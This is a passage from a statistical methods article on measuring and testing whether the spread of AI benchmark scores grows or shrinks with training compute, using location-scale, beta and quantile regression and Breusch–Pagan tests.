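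Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to its estimates, and each label stands for a 90% interval. If errors in z are normal, s is half the width of the interval divided by 1.645. The last column below shows s for the running example.

| Label | 90% interval | s | Apparent SD in logit (true value 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
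| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The confidence labels are unevenly distributed over the compute range. In a 2026 table, Epoch AI marks its estimate of 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as Confident. Its estimates for GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵) and xAI's Grok 4 (5.0 × 10²⁶) are Speculative, and most closed models from 2026 have no estimate. If every small model were Confident and every large one Speculative, the apparent standard deviation would rise by 60%, from 0.55 for small models to 0.88 for large ones, even if the true spread were the same.

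Correcting for this is easy when s is known, but often it isn't. For GPT-4, Epoch AI's material supports three values of s. The interval in its notes on the estimate runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies an s of 0.22. The 2026 table labels the estimate Likely, which implies 0.61. Epoch AI's guide to estimation gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate, which implies 0.91. Subtracting b²s² would remove 0.03 from the variance with the smallest s and 0.53 with the largest, while the true variance in the running example is only 0.25.

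It's therefore safer to repeat the whole analysis using only Confident estimates. If the spread still rises with compute, the result is much more credible. If it doesn't, the original rise could have come from estimation errors, but it could also have been real and confined to the largest models, which this check mostly removes. Mertens and colleagues ran a similar check by dropping the 16 models with outside estimates. Their main conclusions held, but those were about what drives scores, not whether the spread changes.

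### Fine-tuned versions of one base model

A leaderboard with thousands of entries may contain only a few hundred independent training efforts. In the v2 data, Zhang and colleagues count 633 entries based on Llama 3-8B, all with the same training compute of about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. In the MIT data, 770 entries derive from 211 base models. *AI Cartography* calls this pseudo-replication. Besides fine-tuned versions, it mentions merges, which combine the parameters of several models, and quantizations, which store the same parameters at lower numerical precision.

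Entries that share a base model are not independent, so the data hold less information than their size suggests, which weakens any statistical test. The dependence can also create a false trend in the spread. Entries differ partly because of their base models and partly because of what people did to those models afterwards. Suppose the standard deviation of logit scores is 0.4 between base models and 0.3 between versions of the same one. Over many base models, the total is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, but at a level of compute where nearly every entry comes from a single base model, we would see only 0.3. A popular base model therefore lowers the measured spread at its own level of compute, and if the most popular ones are small, the spread will seem to rise with compute.

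Errors in compute, by contrast, add nothing to the spread within such a group. All 633 versions of Llama 3-8B share one compute estimate, so any error in it moves them together. The b²s² from the previous calculation is therefore part of the variance between base models.

One solution is to keep a single entry per base model, preferably the developer's own chat version. Keeping the best entry instead would make popular base models look better than they are, because the best of many versions tends to be better than the best of a few. If versions vary normally with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best of 10 is on average 0.46 above the mean and the best of 200 is 0.82 above it. The alternative is to keep all the entries and estimate the spread between base models separately from the spread between versions of the same base model, which requires a column that identifies the base model. This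 is better for forecasting what people will do with a given base model, because only the spread between versions matters then.

### Noise from a finite number of questions

Luck in the choice of questions adds a variance of p(1−p)/n to a score, so it matters far more on short tests than on long ones. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition also used as a benchmark, has 30 questions, while MMLU-Pro has about 12,000. At p = 0.5, the standard deviation from this source is 0.091 on AIME 2024 and 0.0046 on MMLU-Pro.

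To remove this noise, we subtract its variance from the total. Suppose the scores of models with similar compute have a standard deviation of 0.12 on both tests. Noise makes up more than half the variance on AIME, so removing it lowers the standard deviation to √(0.0144 − 0.0083), or about 0.078. On MMLU-Pro, the standard deviation is still 0.12. The noise also changes with compute, because p does. On 30 questions, its standard deviation rises from 0.055 at a score of 0.10 to 0.091 at 0.50, so we calculate it for each model and average the noise variances over models with similar compute.

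Subtracting p(1−p)/n can remove too much. Hard questions tend to be hard for every model, so a test that happens to contain many of them lowers all the scores together, which shifts the centre but adds little to the spread. The formula is also too large for scores averaged over several runs, because it includes randomness in the model's answers, which averaging reduces. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and publishes standard errors, which are better to use. The formula can also remove too little. *AI Cartography* found that answers to some leaderboard questions are related even after accounting for a model's ability, which makes scores noisier than the formula implies. An analyst who has every model's answer to every question can instead resample the questions many times and measure how much the spread changes.

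Scores on short tests can vary widely between runs of the same model. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random numbers used to pick each word. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs, with the largest on AIME 2024 and another short mathematics test. On a 30-question test such as AIME 2024, the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points if the answers are independent, so for the larger figures, either the answers were not independent or the figures describe a full range. The variation shrank sharply when they averaged at least ten runs, which they recommend as a minimum.

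### Dates, developers and test conditions

Scores also differ among models with equal compute because some models are newer. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared technical progress between their first and last periods had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5, which raises scores by about 0.69 on the logit scale. If half the models at some level of compute come from each period, the age difference alone contributes a standard deviation of about 0.35, raising the total in the running example from 0.5 to 0.61. All the models at the highest levels of compute are recent, so the spread would seem to fall there. A forecast for next year's models needs the spread among models of similar age, so the table should include release dates.

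The data should also name each model's developer. A forecast's spread should include differences between developers if the next model could come from anyone, but if we already know that it will come from Google, only the variation among Google's models is relevant.

Test conditions can affect a score as much as the model does. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to different settings. The gap is 0.42 on the logit scale, almost one standard deviation in the running example. Epoch AI also found models that scored 13–15% on the same test, well below chance, because they didn't put their answers in the required format. Such failures widen the spread among weak models without showing any difference in scientific knowledge. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing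 the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points, and that running the same model on a different computing cluster moved them by up to 8. An analyst should take all scores from one test procedure where possible and otherwise record which procedure produced each score.

Reasoning models add another setting, the amount of computing they do before answering. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at medium and high effort, and Claude Opus 4.6 at settings that range from no thinking to a budget of 120,000 tokens. A model's training compute is the same at every setting, so any difference in score between settings adds to the spread. Since older and smaller models mostly lack such settings, this source of spread grows with training compute. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because their data didn't include the compute used in answering. That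 was reasonable for data ending in March 2025, but it would now remove most frontier models. It is now better to fix a budget in tokens or dollars per question, or at least to record it and compare models with similar budgets.

### Selective release and contamination

Developers don't publish everything they train. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, using data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. It found that an undisclosed policy let a few favoured companies test many variants privately and release only the best one.

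This kind of selection raises the centre and narrows the spread. Suppose a company's variants differ with a standard deviation of 0.30 in logit. If it always releases the best of ten, its releases will average 0.46 above its mean variant, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. If the companies with the most compute also test the most variants, the spread among released models will fall as compute rises. A forecaster who only wants to predict released models could treat that fall as real, but it would not be evidence that training itself becomes more predictable at scale.

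Contamination can narrow or widen the spread. If every model has seen the answers, they all score near the ceiling. If only a few have, they become outliers. Zhang and colleagues describe a model called Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which scored 0.83 on a reasoning test called BBH and 0.48 on the hardest level of MATH. The next-best models with the same base, Llama 3.2-1B, reached only 0.36 and 0.08. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, though the model's name suggests deliberate tuning to benchmarks. They point out that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement, whereas an isolated jump may come from leaked questions or from tuning to the test.

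Benchmaxx's MATH score is 2.4 logits above the next-best model's. If 46 other versions at the same level of compute had a standard deviation of 0.30, adding one model 2.4 above their mean would increase the standard deviation by half, to about 0.45. The interquartile range, the distance between the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles, would barely change, so it's worth calculating alongside the standard deviation.

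Deleting outliers by eye is risky, because exceptional models are part of what we're trying to measure. Comparing scores with those on a newer test of the same skill is a fairer way to check for contamination. Zhang and colleagues compared 90 frontier models' scores on AIME 2025 with their scores on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems, to see whether models released after AIME 2025 did better on it than their MATH-500 scores would predict. The difference was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). They tested for an average shift, which could miss a few badly contaminated models, but the same comparison works for individual models. A model that does far better on an old test than on a new one of similar difficulty is a good candidate for exclusion, provided that the analyst sets the cut-off before looking at the spread.

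## Writing down and fitting a model of both centre and spread

Ordinary regression uses one equation for the centre of the scores and treats the spread as a single unknown number. A location-scale model adds a second equation for the spread, and one table of scores and training compute is enough to estimate both.

### Two equations instead of one

Let y be the logit of a model's score, corrected for guessing where necessary. Ordinary linear regression assumes

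y ~ Normal(μ, σ²), with μ = α + βz.

At any level of compute, the logits follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean rises by β for each tenfold increase in compute, while σ is the same for every model. The location-scale version keeps this and adds

log σ = δ + γz,

where log is the natural logarithm (z is still a base-10 logarithm) and γ is the spread coefficient. Ordinary regression is the special case in which γ is zero.

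The equation uses log σ because a standard deviation can't be negative. If σ itself followed a straight line, say 0.5 + 0.1(z−24), it would reach zero at z = 19 and be negative below that. *Distributional Regression for Data Analysis* (Klein, 2023) gives the same reason for the logarithm. The logarithm also makes γ easy to interpret, since each tenfold increase in compute multiplies σ by e^γ, which is 1.22 for γ = 0.2 and 0.82 for γ = −0.2. Some analysts model the logarithm of the variance instead, which doubles the coefficient, so it's worth checking which one a paper reports.

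In the running example, the mean logit was −0.5 + 0.8(z−24) and σ was 0.5 everywhere. To let the spread change with compute, we write log σ = δ + γ(z−24), with δ = log 0.5. We subtract 24 from z so that δ is the log of the spread at 10²⁴ FLOP, where there are data. The table shows three invented values of γ, and its last two columns give the range that contains the middle 80% of scores.

| γ | σ at z = 22 | σ at z = 24 | σ at z = 26 | Scores at z = 22 | Scores at z = 26 |
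|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.04–0.24 | 0.66–0.82 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06–0.19 | 0.61–0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.07–0.16 | 0.54–0.89 |

Every row has the same median scores, 0.11 at z = 22 and 0.75 at z = 26. Fitting only the centre would give roughly the same curve for all three rows, but at 10²⁶ FLOP the best tenth of models would score above 0.82 in one row and above 0.89 in another.

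### How a distant model moves the spread coefficient

The usual way to estimate the four unknowns is maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed scores most probable. For n models with independent scores, the logarithm of the likelihood is

ℓ = −Σ [log σᵢ + (yᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²)] − (n/2) log 2π,

where μᵢ and σᵢ come from the two equations at model i's compute. The two terms in the bracket pull in opposite directions. A larger σᵢ makes the first term worse but makes a big miss less costly in the second. If γ is zero, the values of α and β that maximise ℓ are the least-squares ones.

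To see what determines γ, let rᵢ = (yᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ, the distance of model i from the curve in standard deviations. If log σᵢ increases slightly, ℓ changes at the rate rᵢ² − 1. The same expression appears in the code for the normal distribution in gamlss-dev's *GAMLSS Infrastructure for Flexible Distributional Regression* (2024), the manual for a statistics package. Models more than one standard deviation from the curve therefore push the local spread up, and closer ones push it down. For γ, each model's push also depends on its compute:

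rate of change of ℓ with γ = Σ (zᵢ − 24)(rᵢ² − 1).

This sum is zero at the best fit. The sum of rᵢ² − 1 is also zero there, which is the condition for δ.

A model at z = 26 that lies three standard deviations from the curve adds 2 × (9 − 1) = 16 to the sum, whether it is above or below the curve. With σ = 0.5, its score is either 0.93 or 0.40, compared with 0.75 for a model on the curve. A model exactly on the curve at the same compute adds 2 × (0 − 1) = −2, so eight of them balance the distant one. At z = 22, the distant model would add −16 and lower γ. At z = 24, it would add nothing to the sum but would still raise δ.

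How much γ changes depends on the other data. Suppose a hundred models have z values centred on 24 with a standard deviation of 0.95, about the range in the MIT data, and the fit gives γ = 0. Adding the distant model at z = 26 raises γ to about 0.06. A few contaminated or badly tested models at one end of the compute range could produce the entire γ of 0.2 in the running example.

One protection is to replace the normal distribution with a t distribution, which has heavier tails and therefore makes distant models less surprising. With four degrees of freedom, rᵢ² − 1 becomes 5rᵢ²/(4 + rᵢ²) − 1, which can never exceed 4. The model at z = 26 then adds 4.9 to the sum instead of 16. (For this distribution σ is no longer the standard deviation, which is 1.41σ.)

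We can also include known errors in the likelihood. If the random choice of questions adds a variance of vᵢ to the logit and the error in the compute estimate has a standard deviation of sᵢ in z, we replace σᵢ² with σᵢ² + vᵢ + β²sᵢ² throughout. The spread coefficient then describes only the spread that those errors don't explain. This correction ignores that noise in z also flattens the estimated slope, but the flattening is small if sᵢ is small compared with the range of z.

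### A precedent in research on training data

Models of this kind are rare in research on scaling. *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (Covert, Ji and colleagues, 2024) fits one to a different quantity, the drop in a classifier's error when one more example joins a random training set of k examples. The drop depends on which other examples are in the set, so the paper gives it a normal distribution with mean c/k^a and variance s²/k^b. The logarithm of the standard deviation is then log s − (b/2) log k, which is linear in log k, just as log σ is linear in z.

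Covert and colleagues modelled the variance because the gains were most scattered for small training sets, and a fit that ignored this would have given those noisy measurements too much influence. An influential earlier scaling paper by Hoffmann and colleagues had dealt with outliers by using a robust loss and giving less weight to low-compute runs. Covert and colleagues wrote that they had not seen anyone in the scaling-law literature model the variance directly.

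For small neural networks, b was mostly between 1 and 2, so the standard deviation fell by a factor of about 3 to 10 for each tenfold increase in data. The average gain typically fell by a factor of 10 to 30. The spread therefore shrank in absolute terms but tended to grow relative to the average, so whether it grows or shrinks again depends on the unit. The power law described the variance closely for neural networks and logistic regression, but less well for some examples with support vector machines, an older type of classifier. These results don't establish how benchmark scores behave as compute grows, but the same method can be applied directly to that question.

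### The general framework

The normal model with two equations is one of the simplest members of GAMLSS, which Robert Rigby and Mikis Stasinopoulos set out in 2005. As Stasinopoulos and Rigby (2007), in *Generalized Additive Models for Location Scale and Shape (GAMLSS) in R*, explain, the analyst first picks a distribution for the response, usually one with up to four parameters. The first two, μ and σ, normally describe location and scale. Any others describe shape, such as skewness or the heaviness of the tails. Each parameter θ then has its own equation:

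g(θ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

The link function g keeps the parameter within its permitted range. It is often a logarithm for parameters that must be positive and a logit for those between 0 and 1, while a parameter without limits needs no transformation. The right-hand side, called the predictor, can contain ordinary terms, each with a coefficient b, and smooth curves h whose shape comes from the data. The equations can contain different variables, and Stasinopoulos and Rigby note that it's seldom necessary to model every parameter.

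A smooth curve in the equation for log σ would allow the spread to rise up to 10²⁴ FLOP and fall afterwards, which a single γ cannot represent. Without some restraint, such a curve would follow every accident in the data. The fit therefore maximises a penalized likelihood, for example

ℓ − ½λ ∫ h″(z)² dz.

The integral measures how much the curve bends. A large λ forces h toward a straight line, and a λ near zero lets it bend freely. Software can choose λ from the data, but estimating a curve for the spread takes many models. Even if the centre is known exactly, ten models at one level of compute determine σ only to within about 22% (one standard error). For most benchmarks, which have few models at high compute, a straight line for log σ is a sensible starting point.

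A medical example shows why statisticians wanted this framework. Stasinopoulos and Rigby use counts of CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, in uninfected children whose mothers had HIV. The counts vary less as the children get older. Twelve plots with different transformations of the counts and ages showed no clear way to make the spread constant, so transforming the data doesn't always work in practice.

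Klein modelled wasting (low weight for height) among about 1,500 children in the Nigerian state of Kano. Letting σ depend on age and sex improved the fit, even after a penalty for the extra coefficients. A model with constant σ underestimated the risk of severe wasting in children younger than ten months and overestimated it in those older than 40 months. Both models used the same form of equation for the average child, but severe wasting is far from the average, so its estimated risk depends heavily on the spread.

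### Fitting the equations in turn

The standard fitting method, the RS algorithm (after Rigby and Stasinopoulos), improves one equation at a time. For the normal model it works like this:

1. Start with constants, such as the mean and standard deviation of all the logits.
2. Hold every σᵢ fixed and fit the equation for μ by weighted least squares, giving each model a weight of 1/σᵢ².
3. Hold every μᵢ fixed. For each model, calculate log σᵢ + (rᵢ² − 1)/2 and regress the results on z. The new intercept and slope are the new δ and γ.
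4. Repeat the second and third steps until the fit barely changes.

If an equation contains smooth curves, an inner loop also updates them one at a time, fitting each to what the other terms leave unexplained, and repeats until the curves barely change.

The third step is the least familiar, so I illustrate it with invented numbers. Equal numbers of models at z = 22, 24 and 26 have standard deviations of 0.34, 0.50 and 0.75 around the curve, as in the bottom row of the earlier table. The algorithm starts with σ = 0.5 everywhere and, for simplicity, the correct μ. The average values of r² are then 0.45, 1.00 and 2.23. Adding half of r² − 1 to log 0.5 gives −0.97, −0.69 and −0.08, and a line through these values has a slope of 0.22. The next two rounds give slopes of 0.204 and the correct value, 0.200.

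The spread also affects the estimated centre, through the weights in the second step. With γ = 0.2, a model at z = 22 gets five times the weight of one at z = 26. This makes sense if the scores of large models really do vary more, since each score then gives less information about where the curve is. But if γ is wrong, the curve can depend too heavily on one end of the data.

Alternating works well for the normal distribution because, in large samples, errors in the estimated centre and spread are unrelated. For distributions where they are strongly related, Stasinopoulos and Rigby offer the CG algorithm, which accounts for the relationship. Either method can stop at a local optimum. Stasinopoulos and Rigby tried different starting values to check for this and generally found no problem in the data they analysed. In small samples, the likelihood can also grow without limit, for instance when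 the curve passes exactly through an isolated model at high compute and σ there shrinks toward zero. A penalty on very small values of σ prevents this.

### Software

The most established software is the R package *gamlss* (Stasinopoulos and Rigby, 2025), version 5.5-0 of which came out in August 2025. The running example takes one line: `gamlss(y ~ z, sigma.formula = ~ z, family = NO)`, where NO stands for the normal distribution. Changing NO to TF gives the t distribution. The companion package *gamlss.dist* provides more than 100 distributions, according to the project's website (GAMLSS, *Generalized Additive Models for Location, Scale and Shape*).

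A newer package, *gamlss2*, is designed to be faster and accepts a wider range of smooth terms. In it, the same model is written `gamlss2(y ~ z | z, family = NO)`, with the equation for the spread after the vertical bar. Zeileis, Stauffer and colleagues still listed it as version 0.1-0 in a build from 28 November 2026, so its behaviour may change.

According to the gamlss-dev manual, the package's predicted distributions treat the estimated coefficients as exact. With few models, or far beyond the data, those distributions will be too narrow. Klein reports that confidence intervals from GAMLSS fits frequently contain the true value less often than they should, though the software may be part of the cause. Bayesian versions, which the R package *bamlss* can fit, did better in simulations. Klein also recommends *mgcv*, which covers fewer distributions but is numerically more stable.

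### Modelling the score itself with beta regression

Beta regression works with scores directly, so the fitted mean is a mean score and not a mean logit. It assumes that a score y between 0 and 1 has the density

f(y) = Γ(φ) / [Γ(μφ) Γ((1−μ)φ)] · y^(μφ−1) · (1−y)^((1−μ)φ−1),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Here μ is the mean score and φ is the precision. The variance is

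μ(1−μ) / (1+φ),

so a higher φ means a narrower spread. Elamir (2026), in *Percentile-Focused Regression Method for Applied Data with Irregular Error Structures*, describes the usual setup, with a logit link for μ and a logarithm for φ. With compute as the predictor, this gives logit(μ) = α + βz and log φ = κ + ηz. Because φ measures precision, a negative η widens the spread. When φ is large, an η of −0.4 has about the same effect as a spread coefficient of 0.2 would have on the standard deviation of scores with the same mean.

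*Model selection criteria in beta regression with varying dispersion* (Bayer and Cribari Neto, 2014) uses σ² = 1/(1+φ) instead, which makes the variance μ(1−μ)σ². Since μ(1−μ) is the largest variance possible for a given mean, σ is the standard deviation as a share of its maximum. For φ = 16, the share is about 24%.

Even a constant φ implies that the spread in scores changes with compute, because μ(1−μ) does. The running example now uses the curve for the mean score, with φ = 16 to match the example's spread at z = 24.

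| z | Mean score | SD of score, constant σ in logits | SD of score, constant φ | SD of logit, constant φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.11 | 0.049 | 0.076 | 0.92 |
| 24 | 0.38 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.53 |
| 26 | 0.75 | 0.094 | 0.105 | 0.61 |
| 28 | 0.94 | 0.030 | 0.059 | 1.30 |

Both models hold their spread parameter constant, but at 10²⁸ FLOP the standard deviation of scores is twice as large in one as in the other. If the data really had a constant φ and an analyst fitted a normal distribution to the logits, the spread would seem to fall and then rise. The analyst would estimate a negative γ from small AI models alone and a positive γ from large ones alone. Fitting both kinds of statistical model is a sensible check. If γ is clearly positive and η clearly negative, the conclusion that spread grows doesn't depend on which baseline the analyst chose.

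Modelling φ incorrectly also affects the estimate of the centre. Bayer and Cribari Neto simulated 5,000 datasets in which the precision varied with a predictor, and found that the estimated slope of the mean was considerably more variable when the fit wrongly held precision constant.

They also studied how to choose the variables for each equation. Choosing for both equations at once was unreliable in samples of realistic size. It worked better to choose the variables for the mean first, with constant dispersion, and then those for the dispersion. With ten candidate variables, this also reduces the number of fits from 1,050,625 to 2,050.

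Another reason to start with the centre is that errors in its curve look like spread. Suppose the true curve bends at high compute and the fitted line misses the typical logit there by 0.3. With a true σ of 0.5, the apparent σ is √(0.25 + 0.09), or about 0.58, even though models are no more varied. In beta regression, the estimates for mean and dispersion are also not independent, unlike those in the normal model, as Canterle and Bayer (2017) point out in *Variable dispersion beta regressions with parametric link functions*. An analyst should therefore try a more flexible curve for the centre before believing any change in φ.

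### Scores of exactly zero or one

A score of exactly 0 or 1 has no logit, and beta regression can't use it either. Clipping such scores would again make the measured spread depend on an arbitrary limit.

If the number of questions is available, it's better to model the number of right answers. The beta-binomial distribution, which is available in *gamlss*, assumes that each model has its own long-run success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and that luck determines how many of the N questions it gets right. A model can then get none or all of them right without causing any difficulty. The variance of the score is

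μ(1−μ) · [1/N + (1 − 1/N)/(1+φ)],

where the first term in the bracket is mostly luck and the second is the spread between models. With μ = 0.5 and φ = 16, the standard deviation is 0.150 on a 30-question test and 0.121 on a very long one. The beta-binomial still assumes that luck is independent between models, which is not quite true when they all answer the same questions.

Another option is to treat an extreme score as incomplete information. If scores are rounded to the nearest question, a model that gets 0 out of 30 has a score below 0.5/30, or a logit below −4.08. The model then contributes the probability of a score below that point to the likelihood. The add-on package *gamlss.cens* does this.

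An inflated beta distribution gives exact zeros and ones their own probabilities, each with its own equation. This suits zeros that arise differently from other low scores, for example when a model never puts its answers in the required format. It is less suitable when a weak model got every question wrong, since it might have answered the next one correctly.

### Developers, dates and shared base models

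Compute is not the only reason scores differ, and a fuller version of the normal model is

μ = α + β(z−24) + ρt + dⱼ + uₖ

log σ = δ + γ(z−24) + κt,

where t is the release date in years, dⱼ is the effect of developer j and uₖ is the effect of base model k.

The date belongs in the first equation so that progress over time doesn't count as spread. It may also belong in the second, because developers' methods could become more or less alike over time. If compute and date rise together and the second equation leaves out the date, γ will include some of that change. Including both reduces this bias but makes γ less certain. If all the models above 10²⁵ FLOP come from the same year, κ and γ are hard to estimate separately.

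The developer effects can be fixed or random. Fixed effects are estimated as a separate number for each developer, which works for forecasting Google's next model but not the first model from a new company. Random effects are treated as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the fit also estimates its standard deviation. A forecast for an unknown developer can then include that standard deviation in its spread.

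Random effects also help with base models that have many fine-tuned versions. They shrink each base model's estimated effect toward zero, more strongly when it has few versions. With the earlier standard deviations of 0.4 between base models and 0.3 between versions of the same one, a base model with one entry gets an estimated effect of 64% of that entry's distance from the curve. With ten entries, the estimate is 95% of their average distance.

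But adding these effects changes what γ means. Once uₖ is in the equation for the centre, σ describes only the differences between versions of the same base model. Suppose this spread stays at 0.3 while the spread between base models grows from 0.27 at z = 22 to 0.60 at z = 26. The total spread rises from 0.40 to 0.67, yet γ would be close to zero, because the usual random effect has the same standard deviation at every level of compute. An analyst could easily conclude, wrongly, that the total spread doesn't depend on compute.

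The simplest remedy is to keep one entry per base model and leave out uₖ. Using all the entries requires a third equation that lets the standard deviation of uₖ depend on z. Bayesian software such as Stan can fit all three equations together.

### Quantile regression

The main alternative to GAMLSS is quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978. It fits a separate curve for each quantile, such as q(z) = a + bz for the 0.9 quantile, without assuming a normal, beta or any other distribution. This helps when the distribution has an unusual shape, such as the two peaks that repeated training runs sometimes produce.

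The fit minimises the pinball loss. For a quantile τ, the loss for a model with logit y is

τ(y − q) if y is at or above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q.

For τ = 0.9, a model one unit above the curve adds 0.9 to the loss, and a model one unit below it adds 0.1. Suppose 90 of 100 models at one level of compute are below the curve and 10 are above. Raising the curve slightly increases the loss by 0.1 times the shift for each of the 90 and reduces it by 0.9 times the shift for each of the 10. The increase and the reduction are equal, so the curve already minimises the loss at that level of compute. With τ = 0.5, the two sides count equally, and the result is the median.

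The gap between two fitted quantiles measures the spread. For a normal distribution, the 0.9 and 0.1 quantiles are 2.56σ apart. In the running example with γ = 0.2, this gap in logits grows from 0.86 at z = 22 to 1.28 at z = 24 and 1.91 at z = 26. If both quantile curves are straight lines, the gap changes by the difference between their slopes for each tenfold increase in compute, so parallel lines mean a constant spread.

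Because the quantile curves are fitted separately, they can cross. With γ = −0.2, the gap between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles shrinks from 1.91 at z = 22 to 0.86 at z = 26. Straight lines through those quantiles would meet near z = 29.3, and beyond that the 0.9 quantile would be lower than the 0.1 quantile, which is impossible. Quantiles can't cross in a location-scale model, because σ is always positive. Klein cites several methods that prevent crossing, but even with them, a forecast far beyond the data depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curves.

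Quantile regression also needs more data. If logits are normally distributed, estimating the spread from the gap between the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles takes about 2.7 times as many models as using the standard deviation, for the same precision. The problem is worse for extreme quantiles because, among 100 models, only about two lie above the 0.98 quantile, and these may be the contaminated ones.

A single high quantile, such as the 98% boundary that Zhang and colleagues fitted, can't distinguish a higher centre from a wider spread. In the running example, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, the 0.98 quantile of the logits rises from 0.53 at z = 24 to 2.63 at z = 26. A model with a constant σ of 0.5 and a β of 1.05 gives the same two values. But the median score at 10²⁶ FLOP is 0.75 under the first model and 0.83 under the second, so fitting the median as well as the boundary would distinguish them.

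## Testing whether the spread depends on compute

A fitted location-scale model almost never estimates γ as exactly zero, even if the true spread is constant, so an analyst has to check whether chance could have produced the estimate. A small p-value is not enough to show that the spread changes, because several common mistakes in the equation for the centre can be mistaken for a changing spread.

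### Residuals by level of compute

It's best to start with a plot. We first fit the centre and subtract the fitted value from each model's logit. We then sort these residuals by compute, cut them into groups and plot the standard deviation of each group against z.

The groups should contain equal numbers of models rather than cover equal ranges of compute. Zhang and colleagues note that the number of models per compute interval is highly uneven and changes over time. A scatter plot looks wider where there are more models, even if the standard deviation is the same. If scores are normally distributed, the gap between the best and worst of 10 models averages 3.1 standard deviations, and for 100 models it averages 5.0.

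With 50 models in a group, the standard error of the standard deviation of their residuals is about 10%, so a 15% difference between two groups is weak evidence that their spreads differ. Measuring each group's standard deviation around its own mean also helps, because it separates spread from errors in the curve for the centre. If a group's mean residual is far from zero, that curve is wrong at that level of compute.

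### The Breusch–Pagan test

The usual formal test comes from Pagan and Breusch (1979), in *A Simple Test for Heteroscedasticity and Random Coefficient Variation*. It needs only an ordinary regression and its residuals:

1. Fit the centre by least squares and square each residual.
2. Divide the squares by their average, which gives a number gᵢ for each model. The mean of these numbers is 1.
3. Regress gᵢ on z. For small γ, the slope is about 2γ.
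4. Take half of the explained sum of squares, which is the variation in gᵢ that the fitted line accounts for. If the spread is constant, this statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of large samples.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4 for 50 models at z = 23 and 0.6 for 50 models at z = 25. The average squared residual is 0.26, so gᵢ averages 0.62 in the first group and 1.38 in the second. The line's explained sum of squares is 100 × 0.385² = 14.8, and half of that is 7.4. If the spread were constant, a value at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

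The original test relies heavily on normality. For a normal distribution, the squared standardised residual has a variance of 2, which is where the "half" comes from. For a t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the variance is 5. The statistic is then 2.5 times too large on average, and the false alarm rate rises from the intended 5% to more than 20%. Roger Koenker's later version estimates this variance from the data, and its statistic is n times the R² of the regression in step 3. This version is the default in R, according to the R Project's help page, *Breusch-Pagan Test*.

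Another default on that page needs changing. The function tests whether the spread depends on any of the predictors in the main regression. Mertens and colleagues' regression has 15 predictors, including indicators for periods and developers. If only compute affects the spread, and a test on compute alone would detect the change in 88% of samples, a test on all 15 would detect it in fewer than half. Writing `bptest(y ~ z + t, varformula = ~ z)` keeps release date t in the equation for the centre and tests compute alone. Adding z² to the second formula lets the test detect a spread that rises and then falls.

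### Likelihood ratios and information criteria

A likelihood-ratio test fits the second equation, which the Breusch–Pagan test doesn't do. The model is fitted once with γ free and once with γ = 0, and the test statistic is twice the difference between the two maximised log-likelihoods. Its 5% threshold is again 3.84. In the two-group example, the statistic is 8.0, close to the 7.4 from Breusch–Pagan, and the estimate of γ is log(1.5)/2, or about 0.20. The test also works for beta regression and the t distribution, as long as both fits use the same distribution.

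Information criteria use the same comparison to choose between models. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is −2ℓ + 2k, where k is the number of coefficients, and the Bayesian version (BIC) replaces 2k with k·log n. Lower values are better for both. Freeing γ adds one coefficient, so AIC selects a changing spread whenever the likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds 2, which happens in about 16% of samples even if the spread is constant. With n = 211 models, the BIC threshold is 5.4, which the statistic exceeds in about 2% of samples if the spread is constant. A small improvement in AIC is therefore weak evidence of a changing spread. In Klein's data on wasting in Nigerian children, AIC fell from 5,462 to 5,428 when the spread could vary, which is far more than one or two unneeded coefficients would explain.

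Because of its heavier penalty on extra parameters, BIC may favour a model with constant spread in a small dataset even when the spread changes modestly. Bayer and Cribari Neto ran simulations with four candidate predictors of dispersion and a correct equation for the mean, and counted how often each criterion selected exactly the right predictors. When the real effects were equally strong, BIC did so in 29% of samples of 50 and 94% of samples of 200. When some effects were weak, the rates fell to 2% and 11%, compared with 7% and 35% for AIC.

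AIC has the opposite fault in small samples, where it tends to choose models with too many coefficients, as *Bootstrap-based model selection criteria for beta regressions* (Bayer and Cribari-Neto, 2014) points out. One of the paper's alternatives simulates about 200 datasets from the fitted model, refits the model to each and averages how well the refitted versions predict the real data. An unneeded γ would fit the noise in each simulated dataset and usually make those predictions worse. This method takes more computing than AIC but is practical for a few dozen frontier models.

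### How small a change the data could reveal

A test that finds no change in spread is informative only if it would probably have detected a change large enough to matter. We can calculate that probability in advance if the errors are normal.

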